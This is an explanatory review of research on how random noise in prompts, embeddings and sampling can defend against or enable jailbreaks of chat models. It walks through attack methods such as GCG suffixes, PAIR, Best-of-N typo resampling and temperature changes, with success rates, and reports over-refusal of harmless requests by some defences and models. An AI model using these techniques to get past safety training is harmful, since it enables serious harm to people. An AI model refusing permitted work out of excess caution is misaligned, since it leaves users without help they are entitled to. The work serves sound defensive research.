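# When Random Perturbation Protects Language Model Safety and When It Erodes It

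## Refusals, jailbreaks and the kinds of noise that are added

Companies that build chat systems train their language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as fraud or weapon-making. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer despite that training. Since 2023, researchers have studied the effects of adding random noise to these systems, for example by scattering wrong characters through the prompt or adding small random numbers to the model's internal calculations. The changes are made at random, without searching for one that works.

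The same kind of random typo seems to be able to disable either a jailbreak or a refusal. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) ran the open chat model Vicuna on several randomly altered copies of each prompt and took a majority vote over the replies. The success rate of one jailbreak fell from 98% to below 1%. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) made similar random changes to harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. They tried 25 altered versions of each request, and on most of the models the share of requests that drew a harmful answer rose by 10 percentage points or more.

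### How a model turns text into a reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens and turns the model's output tokens back into text. One wrong character can change how the tokenizer cuts the word around it, so the model may receive quite different tokens even though a person would read the prompt the same way.

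The model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes how the embedding then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP adds the result of working on each position separately. The changing lists of numbers are the model's hidden states, or activations. The weights are the fixed numbers, learned in training, that determine what each layer adds.

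After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and it converts these scores into probabilities. Software then picks the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The software divides each score z by the temperature T before the conversion, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, the software always picks the top-scoring token. Each pick affects all the later ones, so a different word near the start can change the rest of the reply.

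### Where noise can enter

Noise can enter at six places along this path.

| Place | What changes | Who can add the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Letters, digits and symbols in the prompt | Anyone who writes the prompt or passes it on |
| Tokens | Entries in the token sequence | Whoever runs the model |
| Embeddings | The numbers that stand for each prompt token | Whoever runs the model |
| Activations | Hidden states in one or more layers | Whoever runs the model |
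| Weights | The learned numbers themselves | Anyone with a copy of the model |
| Sampling | The pick of each output token | Anyone who can set the temperature or ask again |

Character noise is the easiest kind to add and the most studied. Robey and colleagues insert random characters, replace characters at scattered positions, or overwrite one continuous patch. Vega and colleagues also delete characters, and they test random strings placed before, after or inside the request. The amount of noise is usually set as a percentage of the prompt's length. At 5%, a prompt of 168 characters gets eight changes. With two changes, "Which bread keeps longest?" might become "Whi9h bread keeps lon%est?"

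Two misspelt copies of a prompt often split into different numbers of tokens, a technical problem that token noise avoids. Robey and colleagues switched to token noise when they built a stand-in for their own defence that an attacker could optimise against.

Noise in the embeddings needs a different measure of size, because there are no characters to count. The method in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) treats a prompt's embeddings as one long vector u, draws a random vector η from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and computes

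u + α · ‖u‖ · η/‖η‖

where ‖·‖ is a vector's length. With α = 0.1, every draw moves the embeddings by exactly a tenth of their own length, and only the direction is left to chance. Activation noise works in much the same way but goes into the hidden states while the model runs.

Noise added to a model's weights persists across all later prompts, and its effect may depend heavily on which weights it changes. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without that training, and found that the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as the attention weights did. Quantization, which rounds weights to save memory, resembles weight noise, but the rounding follows a fixed rule and is not random.

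Sampling noise is present in nearly every deployed chat system. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, the number that starts the random draws. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one of the labels "refuse", "partial" and "comply". A few labels changed even at temperature zero, which Larsen attributes to small differences in computer arithmetic and to inconsistent labelling.

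### Refusals and attacks on them

Developers first train a model to predict text, using a very large collection of writing. They then fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a narrower set of examples, so that it follows ordinary instructions and declines harmful ones. The model generates a refusal token by token, like any other reply, so noise at any of the six places can affect it.

A model can respond safely without refusing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, and that this training can be brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a method that rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits. A question about biology may then get a safe, general answer without an apology, which a scoring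 program that looks for apologies will misclassify.

The most important distinction for the two opening findings is between a plain harmful request and an attacked prompt. A plain harmful request has not been altered to get around the model's safety training, and a safety-trained model normally refuses it. An attacked prompt is the same request after someone has rewritten or extended it to make the model comply. In one well-known method, GCG, a program searches for an adversarial suffix, which is a string that makes the model comply when it follows the request. The string is usually gibberish to a human reader. Other attacks use fluent language. In PAIR, for instance, a second language model rephrases the request repeatedly until the target model complies.

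Arditi and colleagues report how often Llama 2 and Qwen chat models gave harmful replies to 159 test requests, with and without GCG suffixes optimised for each request. The same classifier scored both sets of replies. Across the models, the rate was 0% to 9.5% for the plain requests and 28% to 83.5% with the suffixes. Noise can do little to an attack that works nearly every time except disrupt it, and it can hardly raise a refusal rate that is already close to 100%. Defence studies and attack studies disagree partly because they start from these different rates.

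### How researchers score the replies

Somebody, or something, has to label each reply as harmful or not. This judge may be a person, a list of key phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Write JB(R) = 1 if the judge labels reply R harmful, and 0 if it does not. For n attacked prompts with replies R₁ to Rₙ, the attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = (1/n) · ΣJB(Rᵢ)

The harmful compliance rate is the same average taken over plain harmful requests. Many papers call both measures "attack success rate", which makes their figures look more comparable than they are.

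A low score on either rate means little without the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect safety record but be useless. Anthropic calls these false refusals over-refusal and reports very low rates for its 2026 models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in most of the areas it tested. It still found a trade-off when it tested its coding tool on cybersecurity requests. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more of the legitimate ones.

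Noise makes replies harder to judge because it garbles some of them. Suppose a model receives 100 plain harmful requests and, without noise, gives 12 harmful answers and 88 refusals. With heavy noise, it gives 10 harmful answers, 65 refusals and 25 nonsense replies. If the judge counts everything except a refusal as harmful, the measured compliance rate rises from 12% to 35%. If it counts nonsense as safe, the rate falls to 10%. If it excludes nonsense, the rate barely changes, at 10 out of 75, or about 13%.

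In practice, judges make both errors. Robey and colleagues used a key-phrase judge for GCG. When they altered 20% of the characters, the model sometimes replied that the prompt made no sense, and the judge recorded a successful jailbreak because the reply lacked the usual words of apology. That error made their defence look worse than it was. The opposite error makes noise look more protective than it is. Larsen found the lowest compliance rate at the highest temperature but cautioned that the replies there may have been too incoherent to help anyone.

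The measured share of unsafe replies can depend heavily on how invalid replies are counted. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o judged a set of Swahili replies and labelled 88 safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. The unsafe share is 41% if invalid replies count as safe and 72% if they count as unsafe.

Better designs measure the categories separately. Arditi and colleagues give each reply one score for refusal and another for harmful content. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* has a separate label, "broken", for replies that are mostly repetition or contain few letters and digits. Even so, judges disagree. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same 900 replies to eight language-model judges, and the share they labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Many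 of the 100 replies to prompts in coded or scrambled text were garbled, and the number that each judge counted as something other than a refusal ranged from 49 to 100.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did little better than chance on replies to attacks. The human labellers saw only replies that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the easy refusals on which judges do well. The finding therefore applies to borderline replies, and noise produces many of them.

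### Blind changes, searches and repeated tries

A random perturbation and an adversarial suffix can look alike, but only the suffix is produced using feedback from the model. GCG makes about 256,000 queries to the model to produce one suffix, using the results at each step to choose the next change. Searching with feedback usually raises harmful compliance much more than random changes do for a similar number of final attempts. On Llama 2 7B, Vega and colleagues found that the best kind of random change raised the harmful compliance rate by 25 percentage points over 25 tries, while the search method PAIR raised it by 84 points over 27.

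Repeated tries blur this distinction. If each random perturbation has an independent 2% chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply in k tries is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, or about 40% for 25 tries. Someone who keeps the one reply that worked has carried out a crude search, even though each perturbation was random. A defence that takes a majority vote over the same 25 replies would almost never return a harmful one. The two opening findings differ in this respect. Robey and colleagues scored the single reply their defence returned, while Vega and colleagues looked at all 25.

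More draws also give the judge more chances to be wrong. When Vega and colleagues checked their judge against human labels, it wrongly reported a success for 2.4% of prompts with one unaltered reply each. With 25 draws of random character edits, and a single harmful label counting as a success, it did so for 19.7%. Requiring at least three harmful labels out of 25 lowered this to 4.9% but missed about a tenth of the real successes. A single draw can also miss successes. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that one reply matched the verdict from many samples only 92.5% of the time.

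Once the scoring is sound, two questions remain. The first is under what conditions noise breaks the attack before it breaks the refusal. The second is what can be proved about a defence that uses noise. Some of these defences come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change to the input up to a stated size can alter the system's decision. The underlying theory was developed for classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, and it is much less clear what such a proof covers when the model writes its refusal word by word.

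## The case that random perturbation protects

The argument for noise as a defence rests on how attackers find jailbreaks. GCG builds its suffix in about 500 steps. At each step it tries 512 candidates and keeps the one most likely to make the model open its reply with agreement, such as "Sure, here is". It scores each candidate only as an exact sequence of tokens, with no reward for still working after a typing error, so the search can easily end on a suffix that works while nearly all slight variations of it fail.

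The harmful request in front of the suffix survives random errors better than the suffix does, because ordinary language is redundant. A reader can usually understand what a writer wants with one letter in twenty missing, and a model's training text contains many misspelt sentences. If a few random errors disable the suffix but leave the request legible, the model receives something close to a plain harmful request, which it normally refuses. A defence built on this difference does not need retraining, access to the weights, or the ability to recognise the attack.

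Robey and colleagues tested the suffix's fragility directly by changing between 5% and 20% of the characters in suffixes produced by GCG and leaving the request unchanged. At nearly every noise level, the attack's success rate fell by at least half. With 10% of the characters changed, it fell below 1% for some kinds of noise. Their evidence is weaker for the other half of the argument, that the refusal survives the same noise, because they measured this only indirectly, by how few of the noisy attacked prompts led to a harmful reply.

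### How SmoothLLM works

SmoothLLM wraps around an existing model and handles each prompt in five steps.

1. The software makes N copies of the prompt and changes q% of the characters in each copy at random. The changes are insertions, replacements at scattered positions (called swaps) or one continuous patch.
2. The model replies to each copy separately.
3. A judge labels each reply, which gives its JB value.
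4. The software compares the share of harmful replies with a threshold γ, normally 1/2. The vote V is 1 if (1/N) · ΣJB(Rⱼ) > γ, and 0 otherwise.
5. The software picks at random one of the replies whose label agrees with V, and sends it to the user.

Suppose N is 10, and three copies draw harmful replies while seven draw refusals. The harmful share is 0.3, so V is 0 and the user gets one of the seven refusals. A tie also counts as safe, because the share has to exceed the threshold. The method takes a vote because an attack may survive in a single altered copy but is much less likely to survive in most of them.

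The software does not detect whether or where a prompt contains a suffix, so it alters the whole text. The attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, of which the suffix took up about 96. With q at 10%, each copy gets 16 swaps, and on average nine land in the suffix and seven in the request. The noise therefore damages the request, which the defence relies on, almost as much as the suffix it is meant to break. Robey and colleagues also derive a certificate for SmoothLLM, assuming that a suffix always fails once at least k of its characters have changed.

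### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

The main tests used two open models from 2023, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. With swaps and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from about 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. With only two copies (N = 2) and q = 10%, swaps reduced the rate to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. The tie rule explains part of this reduction, since with two copies both replies must be harmful before the user receives a harmful one.

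Patches worked less well, leaving the rate at 39.8% on Vicuna and 11.0% on Llama 2 at the same setting, presumably because an unbroken patch leaves much of the suffix untouched. SmoothLLM also brought the success rates of two related attacks close to zero: RandomSearch, which finds a suffix by trial and error, and AmpleGCG, which uses a model trained to write suffixes. In the comparison across attacks, Robey and colleagues reported the best of several combinations of N and q, so someone who had to fix the settings in advance might see somewhat higher rates.

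PAIR was harder to stop. Its prompts are in ordinary language, with no gibberish for the noise to scramble. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. It did better on GPT-3.5, where the rate fell from 76% to 12%.

SmoothLLM's noise worked better than a much simpler defence, a perplexity filter, against the fluent attack PAIR, but no better against GCG, the fragile attack that inspired SmoothLLM. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose text is very improbable according to a language model, and it reads the prompt only once. Averaged over four models, the filter cut GCG's success rate from 23.75% to 0.5%, and SmoothLLM cut it to 0.75%. PAIR's average success rate was 35.75% with the filter and 21.25% with SmoothLLM.

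It is not obvious why random typing errors should halve the success of fluent prompts. PAIR is also a search and can stop at the first version that works, so small changes may break many of its prompts. Garbled prompts may also draw fewer useful answers of any kind, harmful or not. The accuracy tests give some support to this second explanation.

### What the protection costs

On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two possible answers per question, Llama 2 scored 76.7% without SmoothLLM and 70.3% with it, at q = 5% and N = 20. Vicuna fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. Both drops came with patches, which reduce accuracy least. With swaps, the kind of noise behind the success rates below 1%, Llama 2 fell to 64.3%. Guessing would score 50%, so swaps removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

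On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, swaps lowered Llama 2's score from 33.8% to 24.8%, about the 25% expected from guessing. Robey and colleagues describe the two scores as close, but the undefended model was only about 9 points above that rate. Using more copies recovers some of the lost accuracy. With 5% swaps, Llama 2 scored 55.1% on PIQA with two copies and 64.3% with twenty.

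Robey and colleagues tried to remove this drawback by raising γ to (N − 1)/N, so that the vote counts as harmful only if every copy draws a harmful reply. When the vote is safe, the system answers the original prompt rather than an altered copy. With this change, the models followed harmless instructions as well as they did without a defence, and GCG's success rate stayed between 0% and 2%. But under the published description, an attacked prompt whose altered copies draw refusals would also get a safe vote, and the system would then answer the attack in its original, working form. The low success rates suggest that their program did something else.

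SmoothLLM also has to generate N replies instead of one. The delay can be small when the hardware runs the copies in parallel. On Vicuna, ten copies took about 4.2 seconds per prompt and two took about 3.7. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs around 90 minutes to produce one suffix, while the defence takes only seconds. That comparison slightly favours the defence, because an attacker can reuse a suffix after computing it once, whereas the operator has to run the extra copies on every prompt from every user, and nearly all of those prompts are harmless.

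### Rewriting the prompt

Typing errors make any prompt harder to understand, including one that contains no attack. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, kept SmoothLLM's copies and vote but replaced the errors with rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning. Robey also co-wrote this paper, so it is a successor to SmoothLLM rather than an independent test of it.

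Semantic Smoothing has the protected model itself rewrite the prompt in one of seven ways. The model corrects the spelling, puts the verbs into the past tense, swaps in synonyms, translates the prompt into French, summarises it, paraphrases it, or reformats it with headings and lists. The rewrites vary because the model samples its output tokens, so two summaries of the same prompt will usually differ. These are random perturbations only in a loose sense, since the model reads the prompt before changing it.

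Different rewrites suit different attacks. Correcting the spelling tends to remove a GCG suffix, but it does nothing to a PAIR prompt that has no spelling mistakes. A summary may drop the fictional story that a PAIR prompt wraps around its request. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network, called a policy, that reads the prompt and sets the probability of each rewrite. Training maximised the sum

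E[−JUDGE(F(T(x′)))] + E[CORRECT(F(T(x)))]

where F is the model, T is the chosen rewrite, x′ is an attacked prompt and x is a harmless one. JUDGE is 1 if the model answers and −1 if it refuses. CORRECT is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The policy thus gains from refusals of attacks and from correct answers to harmless questions.

The tests covered 50 harmful requests. For the results below, the researchers built each attack against undefended Vicuna and then replayed it against the defended version. The AutoDAN attack improves hand-written jailbreaks by repeated mutation and selection. The fourth column gives the share of checkable instructions that the model followed, and the last gives the share of its replies that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older model.

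| Defence on Vicuna | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Instructions followed | Replies preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Summaries only | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| Semantic Smoothing with policy | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

Semantic Smoothing defended almost as well as SmoothLLM against GCG and much better against the fluent attacks. Vicuna lost little usefulness, but Llama 2 lost more, with the share of instructions it followed falling from 44.7% to 31.1%. The policy's training set contained GCG attacks, PAIR attacks and prompts from the same instruction test, though not the ones used for scoring. It did not include AutoDAN or the preference test, and the results on both were still good.

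The policy mostly chose summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling or tense changes for harmless prompts. Some of the protection therefore comes from distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts, which noise applied without regard to the prompt cannot do.

Unexpectedly, when Vicuna paraphrased a prompt with a gibberish GCG suffix, it often turned the gibberish into a readable instruction, such as to answer as a poem or a software test. Ji and colleagues showed human evaluators a reply together with two paraphrased prompts, and the evaluators picked the right one 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Of 100 paraphrased prompts, 83 fitted a familiar jailbreak strategy such as role play or an unusual output format. GCG and PAIR may therefore use similar strategies. If so, the GCG version is fragile because it encodes the strategy in an unusual way, while the PAIR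 version can survive a few errors because ordinary English is redundant.

### Noise on the embeddings

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) introduces RESTA, a method that adds noise to the embeddings instead of the text. It needs access to the model's internals, unlike SmoothLLM, but it doesn't need a judge or a second model.

RESTA makes k noisy versions of the user's part of the prompt and leaves the system's own instructions clean. In what the paper calls hard directional noise, each embedding e becomes

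e + z · e/‖e‖

where z is a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The noise lengthens or shortens the list of numbers but does not turn it in a new direction, because the direction may carry much of the meaning. Hase and colleagues also tried noise in all directions, noise at right angles to the embedding, and a "soft" version that scales the noise on each number by that number's share of the embedding.

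The model then writes its reply one token at a time. It picks the top-scoring next token for each of the k noisy versions, and the software adds the most common pick to all of them. This vote repeats for the first 20 tokens, after which the model finishes the reply from the original prompt and those 20 tokens. The method relies on the model usually continuing to refuse once its reply opens with a refusal.

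Voting only on the opening saves a lot of computation. For a reply of 500 tokens and k = 10, RESTA computes 200 tokens for the opening and 480 for the rest, or 680 in all. SmoothLLM with ten copies would compute about 5,000. But RESTA's model writes the rest of the reply with the undamaged attack in its context, and if the opening is ambiguous, nothing in the later steps corrects it.

Hase and colleagues tested RESTA with ready-made attacks from JailbreakBench, a public collection. On Vicuna, RESTA cut GCG's success rate from 94% to 9% at noise level σ = 0.8 and to 2% at σ = 1.0, while SmoothLLM cut it to 7%. RESTA preserved much more of Vicuna's usefulness in a comparison judged by GPT-4o, where the model scored 61.5% without a defence, 57.7% with RESTA at σ = 0.8 and 27.8% with SmoothLLM. The gap between the two defences was smaller on checkable instructions, where Vicuna scored 47% without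 a defence, 31.4% with RESTA and 24% with SmoothLLM.

PAIR was again harder to defend against than GCG. RESTA cut PAIR's success rate from 84.1% to 50% at a noise level that hardly affected usefulness, and to 30.4% at a level that reduced the share of instructions followed to 27.5%. With SmoothLLM, PAIR's success rate was 65.8%. On Llama 2, the only attack tested was random search. RESTA cut its success rate from 69% to 0% with little loss of usefulness, but typing errors combined with RESTA's token voting also cut it to 0%.

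On Vicuna, the same combination left GCG at 44%, so token voting alone does not explain RESTA's gain, and the embedding noise seems to be important. This result should be read with some caution because the researchers chose different types and amounts of noise for different attacks after seeing how each performed. The embedding noise that works best against one attack may not work best against another.

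### Attackers who know about the defence

All of the RESTA results, and most of the others so far, come from attacks designed without the defence in mind, which is a serious gap in the argument. A suffix may be fragile only because the attacker didn't search for a sturdy one. An attacker who knows that the system will add typing errors can mount an adaptive attack, searching for a suffix that still works with those errors in it.

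Robey and colleagues tried to build an attack tailored to SmoothLLM. GCG needs gradients, which show how a small change to each token would affect the model's score, but SmoothLLM has no usable gradient because it draws characters at random and takes a vote. Averaging the gradients over many misspelt copies also failed, because the copies split into different numbers of tokens and their gradients do not line up. The researchers therefore attacked a stand-in for SmoothLLM that adds noise to tokens instead of characters. They used GCG to search for a suffix that did well on average over N noisy versions, then tried that suffix against the real SmoothLLM, where it was no stronger than an ordinary GCG suffix.

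This evidence supports the defence, but it is fairly narrow. The stand-in added token noise to the suffix only, while SmoothLLM adds character noise to the whole prompt, so a suffix that survives one may not survive the other. The failure may also reflect the limits of GCG, and better searches may exist. PAIR does not need a gradient, since it revises its prompts using only the model's replies. For this reason, *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), which presents a later defence of this family, uses PAIR for its adaptive test.

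Ji and colleagues ran PAIR and AutoDAN directly against defended models. On Vicuna, adaptive PAIR succeeded on 76% of requests without a defence, 48% with SmoothLLM's swaps and 34% with Semantic Smoothing. For adaptive AutoDAN, the figures were 90%, 56% and 42%. Both defences still helped, but less than they had against replayed attacks. Semantic Smoothing removed 80% of PAIR's successes when the attacks were replayed, but about 55% when PAIR could respond to the defence. On Llama 2, it cut adaptive PAIR's success rate from 16% to 2% and adaptive AutoDAN's from 36% to 18%.

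RESTA's designers have not run such a test. The obstacle that stopped Robey and colleagues would not arise, because noise on the embeddings leaves the number of tokens unchanged. An attacker who has the weights could therefore average gradients over the noisy versions.

Tests of other defences give reason to expect higher success rates from determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 well-known defences of various kinds against human attackers, language models and search programs. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. None of the published adaptive tests of SmoothLLM or Semantic Smoothing described here involved that much effort, so the attack success rates they measured are better read as a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve.

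### Independent tests on newer models

Both the models and the attack SmoothLLM was designed for, GCG, have changed since it appeared. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 defences on Llama 3.1 8B, using nine attacks on 50 harmful requests each. GCG never succeeded against the undefended model. It succeeded on one of the 50 requests with SmoothLLM, a difference that could easily be chance. Because GCG already failed without a defence, the test could not reproduce the large effect that made the case for noise in 2023.

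SmoothLLM still reduced the average success rate over the nine attacks from 34% to 20%, but the effect varied greatly between attacks. The success rate of Cipher, which hides the request in a code, fell from 40% to 6%, as one would expect if a few wrong characters spoil the code. DeepInception, a fluent attack that uses nested fictional scenes, fell from 42% to 6%, which the fragility argument does not predict. AutoDAN fell from 76% to 48%. CodeChameleon, which presents the request as a programming task, fell only from 62% to 60%, and PAIR from 22% to 20%.

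Thirteen of the other defences had a lower average than SmoothLLM, although two of them did so by refusing every harmless request as well. A paraphrase defence brought the average down to 0.67%, which supports the idea behind Semantic Smoothing that rewriting a prompt works better than adding typing errors against attacks in ordinary language. But paraphrasing also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests to 33.2%, from 8.0% without a defence.

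A second evaluation was less favourable. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public forums and code repositories, and tested them on six open models. The prompts used techniques such as role play and invented personas, and none had been adapted to a defence. The average success rate was 13.3% with no defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with Semantic Smoothing.

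The averages combine very different results across the models. Four of the six refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so noise could not improve their results. Three of these stayed at zero under SmoothLLM and one rose to 4%. Of the two vulnerable models, Granite 4.1 fell from 56% to 49%, a change that could be due to chance, and Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38%.

Pratap and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the typing errors left the role play intact while disrupting the wording that Phi-4's refusals depended on. Taken alone, the rise on Phi-4 would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but it was the largest increase among 30 comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for that. It is better treated as a warning than as a measured effect. The evidence that perturbation failed to protect is stronger, since neither SmoothLLM nor Semantic Smoothing produced a clear improvement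 on either vulnerable model.

A related defence, Self-Denoised Smoothing, has different effects on different models. It hides 30% of the tokens at random, asks the model to fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven restored copies. It halved the attack success rate on Granite 4.1, from 56% to 28%, but the rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 36%. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that a paraphrase defence, which takes no vote, also raised the attack success rate on Mistral 7B above the undefended level, though the test sampled only one reply per prompt.

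In these results, how well a defense works depends fairly consistently on how the attack conveys its request. Noise works best against prompts that depend on exact characters, such as GCG suffixes and ciphers. Rewrites also help against some fluent attacks that a program has found by search or built from a template. Neither helps much against a long role play written by a person, whose wording can change a good deal without changing the trick. DeepInception is an exception, and there may be others.

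Mia and colleagues also ran SmoothLLM on 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, none with an attack attached. The usefulness score in the table combines relevance, quality and helpfulness, and the times include the steps where the system decides whether to use outside tools.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | Llama 3.1 8B, SmoothLLM | Qwen3.5 4B, no defence | Qwen3.5 4B, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
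| Harmful compliance rate | 2.5% | 8.0% | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8.0% | 10.0% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| Usefulness score | 76.0% | 66.6% | 76.4% | 60.1% |
| Seconds per reply | 13.6 | 59.3 | 72.4 | 824.8 |

The SmoothLLM paper reported the same kinds of losses in usefulness and speed, but the delay on Qwen, from just over a minute to almost 14 minutes, would rule out most uses. The first row is more damaging to the argument for noise. These requests contained no suffix or role play, so there was no attack for the typing errors to break. Yet harmful compliance roughly tripled on both models, even with a majority vote. On Llama 3.1 8B, the number of harmful answers to 200 plain requests rose from about five to about 16.

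## The case that it erodes safety: random changes to the prompt and the sampling

Refusal, like compliance with a jailbreak, is a learned response. A model learns to decline requests that resemble the harmful examples in its training data, but it may not decline every readable misspelt version of them. This could explain why SmoothLLM raised compliance with plain harmful requests.

Someone who makes random changes to a prompt needs no skill or knowledge of the model, only enough tries to find a version that the model answers. Sampling can have the same effect without any change to the prompt, because a model that gives even a small probability to opening its reply with agreement will sometimes do so.

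### Random typing errors in plain harmful requests

Vega and colleagues tested this directly on 17 models. They took the 450 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, which cover 45 categories of harm equally, and made 25 randomly altered versions of each, with noise equal to 5% of the request's length. In the main tests the models used greedy decoding, so nearly all the variation between the 25 replies to each request came from the altered text.

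SORRY-Bench's classifier judged each reply against the original request. An attack counted as a success when the share of harmful replies among the 25 exceeded a threshold γ. SmoothLLM's vote uses the same rule with γ at 1/2, but Vega and colleagues kept γ between 0 and 0.08, so an attack needed only one harmful reply at the lowest threshold and three at the highest. Four harmful replies out of 25 would be a successful attack in their test but a safe vote in SmoothLLM. They chose γ separately for each kind of noise, using 1,220 examples labelled by people, to balance false alarms against missed successes.

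On the safety-trained Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models, the most effective kind of noise raised the success rate by about 11 to 21 percentage points compared with a single reply to the unaltered request. The gains were similar, about 11 to 20 points, on Mistral, Zephyr and Vicuna, which had no explicit safety training but still refuse some harmful requests. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B complied with a harmful request after one character was changed at random.

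Changes scattered through the request worked better than a random string inserted in one place, often by a factor of two. An inserted string leaves nearly every word of the request intact, while scattered errors break several words into unfamiliar tokens. Vega and colleagues suggest that this difference in tokenisation explains the gap, but they did not test it. The idea could be tested by comparing misspellings that change the tokens a lot with ones that barely change them.

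Scattered errors are also more likely to hit the one or two words that make a request obviously harmful. Larsen found that models responded more consistently to prompts containing words such as "hack" or "bomb", which fits this explanation. But the correlation was weak (0.18) and came from an exploratory analysis of many features.

Larger models tended to be safer under noise, with some exceptions. Vega and colleagues compared the attack success rates of large and small models from the same family under noise, not how much the noise had raised each model's rate. A larger model could therefore appear safer only because it already refused more requests without noise.

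### Commercial models and newer tests

Random changes also worked on the leading commercial models of 2024. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) combined several kinds of random character noise and generated new versions of each of 159 harmful requests until one got a harmful reply or 10,000 had failed. They checked by hand every reply that the automatic judge had flagged, and counted an incomplete answer as a success if it contained relevant information.

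With one unaltered attempt per request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful replies to 0.6% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. With up to 10,000 altered versions of each request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful replies to 78%, Gemini 1.5 Pro to 50%, and GPT-4o to 89%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 41% with 100 versions.

All of these models are several generations old. There is less evidence on newer ones, and it is less consistent, though Mia and colleagues did find the effect in Qwen3.5 4B, a recent small model.

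*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) found no such increase overall. Maddula rewrote 300 harmful requests in six ways and collected one reply per prompt from five small open models. The rewriting followed fixed rules, so the study tested unusual spelling and symbols rather than random noise. The judge had a separate label for replies where the model misunderstood the request.

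| Change to the request | Harmful replies | Request misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 0.3% |
| Emojis | 20.3% | 0.1% |
| Invisible characters | 17.2% | 0.7% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9% | 6.3% |
| Digits in place of letters | 2.4% | 36.5% |
| Several of these combined | 2.4% | 34.5% |
| Encoded text | 0.1% | 65.6% |

The heavier changes reduced harmful replies mainly because the models could no longer understand the request. Of the 343 prompts that drew a harmful reply when unaltered, the models misunderstood 242 after digits replaced some of the letters, and answered only 67 safely. A judge with only two labels would have counted all of these as improvements in safety.

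The lighter changes are more of a problem for the argument that noise erodes refusals. Mistral 7B produced 273 of the 343 harmful replies to unaltered requests. The other four models produced the remaining 70, out of 1,200 requests, but only 8 when the requests contained emojis and 11 when they contained invisible characters. These four models understood nearly all of the altered requests and refused them more often than the originals. On Mistral, however, emojis raised the number of harmful replies from 273 to 296 out of 300.

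The cause of the improvement is hard to identify because the versions with emojis or invisible characters also turned the request into a question. But the results show that odd-looking text does not necessarily weaken refusals. They are weaker evidence of how often a model would fail if someone tried 25 random versions of the same request.

### Randomness in the sampling

Work on sampling noise goes back to 2023, when Huang and colleagues showed that changing a model's decoding settings, such as the temperature, could be enough to get around its safety training, as Vega and colleagues note. Anyone who runs an open model can change these settings, and many commercial services let customers set the temperature.

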